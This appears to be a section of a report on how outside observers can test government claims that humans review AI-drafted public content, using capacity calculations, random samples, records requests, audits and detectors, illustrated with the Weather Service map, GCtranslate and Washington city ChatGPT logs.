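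A recorded review time that is too short for reading the item can rule out a proper review, unless the reviewer read a printed copy. A long time doesn't prove that a proper review took place, since a page that was open for 20 minutes may have been open while the reviewer was on the phone. Average times also depend on what was reviewed. At the usual silent reading speed, a 40-word post takes ten seconds to read, so an average of 30 seconds could mean that the posts were short or that the reviewers were careless. An office should compare times for items of similar length and type.

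A trend in review times over several months is more informative than any single time. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warns that an officer may check the first few AI reports against notes and recordings, then relax after dozens that seem accurate. If reviewers spend less time per word on equally difficult items, they may have become more efficient or less careful. A falling catch rate for seeded errors would suggest they have become less careful.

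### What proof costs the staff

These records can become a minute-by-minute account of a reviewer's working day. A manager could use the times to push slow reviewers to go faster, which would damage the review that the log is supposed to prove took place. Seeded errors can also feel like traps. Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores on similar tests, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold.

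An office can make monitoring less intrusive by logging only decisions about items, not keystrokes, webcam footage or screen recordings. It should tell staff about seeded errors in advance, as the airport in Buser and colleagues' study did with its fake weapons. It can report results for the team and look at individual scores only after enough tests to make them reliable. It can also delete detailed timing records after a fixed period and keep the versions and names.

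The log can protect reviewers too. If a false post goes out, the log may show that the reviewer had an impossible workload that day, or had refused the post and been overruled.

The work also takes time. In the invented department, noting the sources might add a minute to each of 60 items, or an hour a day. Two seeded items at 15 minutes each add half an hour, and a second reading of three items adds 45 minutes. The total is two and a quarter hours, or 15% more than the 15 hours of checking the department already needs, not counting the time to write the seeded errors and compare the readers' lists. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month trial. EFF reports that review had cut into the time officers saved. An agency already losing some of its time savings to review will be reluctant to add another 15%.

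Most offices have good reason to save the AI draft, the published version, the reviewer's name and the times, because software can do nearly all of the work. A small office with a few low-risk posts a week could keep just these records and have an outsider reread a sample twice a year. An office that publishes medical or safety advice every day has a much stronger reason to test reviewers with seeded errors and use double reading, since a reader who follows a wrong instruction may be hurt before anyone complains.

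Axon's worry about disclosure applies to any agency that keeps its drafts. Saved drafts will reveal embarrassing mistakes, including many that the public never saw. But if the agency deletes the drafts, it also deletes the evidence that its reviewers caught those mistakes.

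## What an outside observer can check

An agency that saves its drafts and tests its reviewers has good evidence of review, but it usually doesn't share it. The table lists five ways an outsider can check a promise of human review, starting with the one that needs the least access.

| Method | What it can refute | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedures | A promise that the agency's own rules contradict | The agency has a review step on paper |
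| Volume and timestamps | A claim that the staff had time to check every item | The claimed review was possible |
| A random sample of publications | A claim that published errors are rare | A low published error rate, within a margin |
| Records requests | A claim about particular items | What changed between draft and publication, and who approved it |
| Auditors with a legal right to see files | A claim that staff reviewed every item | Review of the sampled items, and how well it works |

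A promise to review every item is much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single unreviewed post is enough to disprove it, but confirming it requires evidence that every post was reviewed.

### Published procedures

An outside observer can compare the US National Archives' published rule on human review with its published list of AI tools. Its AI compliance plan (National Archives, 2025) requires human review and validation of all outputs from its approved AI assistant. The *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* lists Google Gemini, probably the same assistant, as in use across email, documents and spreadsheets. The rule therefore seems to cover a one-line email as well as a public web page, so the Archives may be promising no more than the weak reading of review.

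Written procedures are most useful to an outside observer when they contain exceptions to what was promised. If a British department promised that two people read every page before release, the exception for urgent documents in the Whitehall Publisher instructions would show that the promise was too broad. A manual without exceptions is weaker evidence that a promise is kept, because staff may not follow it.

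### Whether the staff had time

An observer can often count an agency's posts and find out roughly how many people review them. Dividing the available time by the volume gives the most time each item could have received:

minutes per item = reviewers × minutes each can work ÷ items

Suppose an office publishes 600 AI-drafted, 500-word items a day and has two reviewers. The observer should make every assumption in the agency's favor, so that a failed test is convincing. If both reviewers read for eight hours without a break, they have 960 minutes in total, or 96 seconds per item. At the usual silent reading speed, 500 words take about 126 seconds. To keep up, the reviewers would have to read more than 300 words a minute all day, with no time left to open a source.

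This refutes a claim that the two reviewers compared every item with its sources, and makes it very hard to believe that they read every item to the end. It can't refute a claim that they glanced at everything, because at ten seconds per item that would take each of them only 50 minutes. The observer therefore needs to know what the agency means by review before doing the division.

The agency may also reply that the two reviewers only coordinate, and that dozens of experts in its program offices each check a few items. This could well be true, so it helps to ask who does the reviewing before counting reviewers. Budgets, staff directories and job advertisements can help with the count. If the same two reviewers handled 60 items a day, they would have up to 16 minutes for each, and the claim would pass the test, although they might not have spent that time reviewing.

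Timestamps are easy to misread. If forty posts appear within one minute at 3 a.m., somebody could still have reviewed them the previous afternoon and scheduled them. Posts that contain information from just before publication are a better clue. If an agency publishes a 500-word summary 60 seconds after the data it describes, nobody had time to read the summary, unless the agency had the data early or only had to fill in a template.

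### The Weather Service map with invented towns

Most outsiders start from a published mistake. For example, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on Saturday, January 3, 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1332*). The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed the stronger gusts missing "Whata Bod" to the south. Neither place exists. Mellen, in *‘Whata Bod’*, reports that the post was taken down on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked officials about it.

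Erica Grow Cei, a Weather Service spokeswoman, said a local office had used AI to create the base map, which "inadvertently displayed illegible city names". She said the office had quickly corrected it. But the map had been public for about two days, and at least two of its names were legible. The agency said it doesn't commonly use AI for public-facing content but doesn't prohibit it. In the statement Mellen quotes, Cei promised careful evaluation of AI results in future but didn't say anyone had reviewed this map.

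Hundreds of employees had been fired, retired or otherwise left the Weather Service in the preceding year, and its parent agency had promised to refill many of the jobs by September. These losses make a rushed check more plausible, but they don't show how many people were on duty in Missoula that Saturday or whether an office with more staff would have caught the names. John Sokich, who worked at the Weather Service for 45 years, told the Post that its policy is to label experimental products and that he thought the missing label was "just an oversight".

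An observer can conclude from the invented towns that nobody compared the place names with a reliable map and acted on the result. Someone may still have looked at the graphic, such as a forecaster who checked the wind figures carefully and ignored the labels.

The map is much weaker evidence about the office's other posts. Suppose an office publishes 2,000 graphics a year. If 0.5% contain a material error, ten are wrong, and if 5% do, 100 are. Either way, there are enough for readers to find a funny one and share it. An error in one graphic picked at random would favor the higher rate by 10 to 1, but that ratio doesn't apply to this map because people noticed it for being wrong.

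In a second example, the Weather Service office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast on November 25 with misspelled place names and the Google Gemini logo. The agency didn't confirm whether AI had made it. Two known mistakes are still weak evidence of an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-made graphics the agency had published.

#### Nonexistent studies in a children's health report

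In May 2025, a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. The news site NOTUS looked up the sources and reported that seven of them did not appear to exist. An epidemiologist credited with one of them told NOTUS she hadn't written it. The Washington Post then found that some links contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and the administration posted a corrected version.

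The White House didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, so there was no specific promise about AI drafts to test. But under federal Information Quality Act guidelines, agencies are supposed to review the quality of information before they release it, however they produced it. The seven missing studies are good evidence that nobody looked up every citation, though many people could still have read the report itself. Looking up each of the seven would have taken a few minutes.

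#### Errors from Canada's translation tool

GCtranslate is the Canadian government's AI tool for translating between English and French. In October 2026, 98.5 FM's *Erreurs de l'IA au fédéral* relayed examples of its mistakes from a journalistic investigation. The tool translated "Buy Canadian Policy" as "Acheter une politique canadienne", which means "buy a Canadian policy". It also misread "cum growth", short for cumulative growth, as a reference to sperm. On November 3, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) described many errors in the tool's first six months.

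The government already had a fairly strict rule on review. During the pilot, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate* listed web pages, official social media posts, and health and safety advisories among the documents in which errors could have serious consequences, and recommended a professional revision service "for peace of mind". The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, dated May 21, 2026, now requires a professional translator to review every "high-impact" translation, a category that includes anything public-facing.

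The mistranslations are errors in the tool's output, which the translators are supposed to correct. They would be evidence against the review only if they had remained in the published text. An observer could search government websites for the wrong phrases, but finding none might just mean that somebody had since removed them.

The notice itself is little help to an outside observer. Under it, departments must confirm within 90 days that they have adopted the tool, but they don't have to report how many public translations a professional reviewed. *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (Government of Canada, 2026) also states that translators "assess the quality of the results". This probably refers to evaluating the tool, but a hurried reader could take it as a promise to check each translation.

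The volume of text does not appear to refute the claim of human review. According to the Government of Canada's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*, GCtranslate had translated about 380 million words by June 30, 2026, roughly a year after its first launch. At the post-editing speeds found in commercial work, 530 to 1,440 words an hour, correcting all of them would take between 264,000 and 717,000 hours. That is a year's work for 240 to 650 people, if each can do 1,100 hours of it a year. The federal Translation Bureau had more than 1,300 employees, according to Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*.

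Even on this extreme assumption, the capacity test doesn't refute the claim. The Bureau's staff have other work, but the rule requires professional review only for high-impact text, and departments may use their own qualified reviewers. The observer needs to know how many of the 380 million words were for the public. The translators' union estimated that 339 translators would lose their jobs, and in October 2026 a federal union was protesting against cuts at the Bureau (The Canadian Press, *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*, 2026). If departments publish more AI translations while the number of translators falls, the same calculation might later show that full review is impossible.

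### A random sample of 200 posts

To judge an agency's posts in general, an observer has to choose which posts to check without regard to whether they look wrong. Suppose a health department publishes several thousand AI-drafted posts a year and says that experts check each one. The observer can list all the posts, pick 200 at random and compare each with its sources.

Assume that 5% of the drafts contain a material error and that a good review leaves 0.5% of the published posts flawed. The sample should then contain about one flawed post if the review takes place and about ten if it doesn't. Chance will move the actual number up or down. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of each result. For *k* flawed posts, the odds in favor of review are

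odds = *e*⁹ ÷ 10ᵏ ≈ 8,103 ÷ 10ᵏ

The 9 is the difference between the two expected numbers, and the 10 is their ratio.

| Flawed posts found | Probability with review | Probability without review | What the result favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.05% | Review, about 810 to 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.23% | Review, about 81 to 1 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.76% | Review, about 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.9% | No review, about 1.2 to 1 |
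| 5 | 0.31% | 3.8% | No review, about 12 to 1 |

Two flawed posts are therefore strong evidence for review, four are barely evidence either way, and five are fairly strong evidence against it. (The exact binomial calculation gives odds of 95 to 1 in favor of review for two flawed posts and 12 to 1 against it for five.) The observer has to combine these odds with whatever else they know. Someone who initially thought the posts were 20 times more likely to be unreviewed than reviewed should, after finding only two flawed ones, think review is about four times more likely than no review.

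The observer should save posts as they appear, because if the department deletes embarrassing posts, a list made in December will omit some of the worst ones from June. The observer should also decide in advance what counts as a material error, and count a mistake that the department copied into six posts as one mistake. At 15 minutes per post, the checking takes 50 hours.

The observer often doesn't know which posts began as AI drafts. If only 40 of the 200 did, the expected number of flawed AI posts is 0.2 with review and 2 without. Finding none would then favor review by only about 6 to 1, compared with about 8,100 to 1 if AI had drafted them all. Errors in the human-written posts would make the result even harder to interpret.

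The odds also compare only no review with good review. Reviewers could read every post and still miss two thirds of the flawed drafts, as the physicians did in the experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients. That would leave about 3.3% of posts flawed, or six or seven in the sample. Finding five flawed posts favors no review over good review by 12 to 1, but it favors this kind of poor review over no review by almost 4 to 1. The sample can therefore show that the department's review isn't protecting the public, but not whether anybody carried it out.

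A low error rate in published posts doesn't show that anyone reviewed them carefully. Suppose the department switches to a better model that makes a material error in only 0.5% of its drafts, and stops reviewing them. On average, one published post in 200 will contain a material error, the same rate as with the old model and careful reviewers. A larger sample doesn't help, because the error rate is the same in both cases. The observer needs to see the drafts to tell careful review from accurate drafting.

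This limit matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the posts are reliable. If a post's advice about heat is accurate, a resident who follows it is equally safe whether or not an expert checked it. But the department promised that an expert checked the posts, and it may have used that promise to avoid labeling them. If nobody is checking, the department may also notice too late that the next model is worse.

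### ChatGPT logs from Washington cities

A public records request, a legal demand for documents an agency holds, can produce the missing drafts. The public radio station KNKX and the public television station Cascade PBS used such requests to ask nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for two years of ChatGPT logs, and they received thousands of pages (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). The article focuses on Bellingham and Everett because they responded fastest and most fully, while Seattle was still sending its logs in installments.

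The reporters then compared the logs with what the cities had sent out. In 2024, Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, signed a letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe that wanted to hire a coordinator for crime victims. Her assistant had given ChatGPT the state's request for proposals and asked it to write the letter and include some facts about violence in Native communities. About half of the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output.

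In Everett, a member of Mayor Cassie Franklin's administration typed a three-sentence prompt, and ChatGPT produced a letter urging a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. The letter went out word for word. Franklin couldn't remember whether her staff had told her that AI wrote it. But a speech she gave at a transit meeting only vaguely resembled the version in the ChatGPT log.

None of the records that the reporters reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although state guidance called for labels. Everett had also told its staff in July 2024 to label AI material released to external audiences for public policy decisions. An observer could use the logs to refute a claim that staff followed these instructions, because it is easy to see whether a document has a label. The logs are much less conclusive about whether staff review all AI-generated content for bias and inaccuracy, as both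 mayors stressed they do.

#### Why unchanged sentences don't prove a lack of review

A reviewer who checks a correct sentence has no reason to change it. Suppose 5% of an office's drafts contain a material error, and a perfect reviewer changes only those. Out of 100 drafts, 95 would go out unchanged. If nobody reviewed them, all 100 would. An unchanged draft is therefore almost equally likely in both cases, so finding one should hardly affect an observer's opinion about whether anyone reviewed it.

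Lund said that she reads AI drafts "top to bottom" and imagined that "a word or two" gets changed to keep the text in her voice. A mayor who does this will sign letters that closely match the chatbot's output, but so will a mayor who signs without reading.

False sentences are far more informative. If a draft contains an invented statistic and the published letter repeats it, either nobody checked that statistic or the check failed. Someone may still have read the letter. A caption in the copy of Sanford's article on public broadcaster OPB's website mistakenly calls Lund the mayor of Everett, though an editor presumably read the article.

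An observer who has both the drafts and the published versions should therefore find the errors in the drafts first, then check whether the published versions correct them. Suppose a city releases 300 drafts, 15 of them contain a material error, and the published versions correct 12. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 96%. The interval is wide, but the catch rate measures how well the review corrects errors, which can't be measured from published versions alone.

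Sanford didn't calculate such a rate, but the logs show employees catching mistakes. ChatGPT invented a state law, a financial document and passenger figures for Bellingham's airport. While drafting part of Everett's comprehensive plan for long-term development, it repeatedly misstated the share of residents in each racial group who struggled with housing costs. A staff member noticed and objected. The city council later approved updates that included large paragraphs of the chatbot's text, and the published plan doesn't appear to contain factual errors.

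That is better evidence of review than any statement by a mayor, at least for this plan, but it doesn't show how well the cities' review works in general. A log records only the mistakes that employees complained about to the chatbot, so it misses the ones nobody noticed and any that someone later corrected in a word processor.

#### What a records request can miss

The cities released no chats by elected officials, although Lund said she had used both ChatGPT and Claude. She said the chats weren't saved because she hadn't been logged in, and that the work was "transitory". So when a city releases no chats, it may be only because nobody saved them. Several of the released logs ended with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export their history, probably because they had heard about the request. This suggests that employees were collecting their own records, in which case the cities were relying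 on them to hand over everything.

US federal agencies have been told by the National Archives that using AI doesn't in itself create a record they must keep.

Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that agencies needn't keep material staff use for "personal convenience", such as unused query results. The National Archives treats an AI output as a likely record if staff have "captured and saved" it in an agency system and used it for official business. If an officer generates a flu fact sheet in a chat window, pastes it into a web page and closes the window, the agency may have saved only the page. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers only what agencies must keep, so a requester can still ask for any draft that exists, preferably soon.

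Federal agencies can also withhold many internal drafts under Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act, which protects frank discussion before a decision. They have a weaker reason to withhold the time of an approval or the reviewer's job title, so a requester should ask for those separately. Robles (2026) reports in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* that HHS, which includes CDC, is testing AI in its handling of records requests. Anyone told that CDC has no drafts could reasonably ask which systems it searched and whether a person checked the result.

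### Auditors who can open the files

GAO and inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to individual agencies, have a legal right to federal agencies' records, so they don't need an agency's permission. They can pick published items at random, pull the draft and log entry for each, and ask the reviewer what they compared the draft with. They can also seed drafts with errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

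If the auditor traces 60 random items and finds a real review behind all of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the agency's items skipped review. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 items. No sample can prove that the agency reviewed every item, but an auditor could honestly call a promise of review "in every case" substantially true.

Auditors have limits too. They can't recover a draft that the software deleted, and reviewers who know about an audit may be unusually careful while it lasts. Auditors also have many other things to examine and rarely make a communications office a priority.

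An outsider can't order an audit but can give someone a reason to start one. After the Washington logs came out, NWPB's *Unpacked* (2026) reported that Bellingham was launching an investigation of an employee who had asked ChatGPT for help steering a large city contract to a preferred vendor. That case concerned procurement, not public content, but it shows that a records request can lead to an inquiry by people who can question staff. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* also credits the reporting with prompting similar news investigations elsewhere in the country.

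### AI-text detectors

Detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. An outside observer can use them without inside access, but they don't show whether anyone reviewed the text. A detector may correctly flag a flu sheet as AI-written even though an expert spent half an hour checking it and found nothing to change. It may pass an unreviewed sheet because a person wrote it, or because someone reworded the AI's draft without checking the facts.

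AI detectors also make mistakes. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Newer ones may do much better on long, unedited passages, but many official posts are short and full of standard phrases, and a letter like Lund's mixes human and AI sentences. If AI drafted 200 of an agency's 1,000 posts, and a detector flagged 80% of those and 5% of the others, it would flag 160 AI posts and 40 human ones, so one in five of its flags would be wrong.

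An observer can reasonably use a detector to decide which drafts to request, but shouldn't cite its score in an article as proof that nobody reviewed a post. Leftovers such as the Gemini logo on the Rapid City forecast or OpenAI's marker in the links of the children's health report are better evidence of AI use. They also show that nobody removed something a careful reader could have spotted.

### What to ask for

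A narrow request is harder to refuse and quicker to answer than a demand for everything about AI. An observer could choose one month and ask for these documents:

- the written review procedure in force that month, with its exceptions
- a list of everything published, including items the agency later corrected or deleted
- for 30 items that the observer picks at random from the list, the prompt, the AI draft, the published version and the approval record
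- the number of reviewers on duty each day and the hours they had for checking
- the results of any test of the reviewers, and a count of the drafts they refused

The press office may be able to answer these questions without a formal request:

- Which of these items did AI help to draft, and how does the agency know?
- Did the reviewer see the final version, and what did they compare it with?
- How many items went out without review, and who allowed it?
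- Does the promise cover translations, images and work by contractors?
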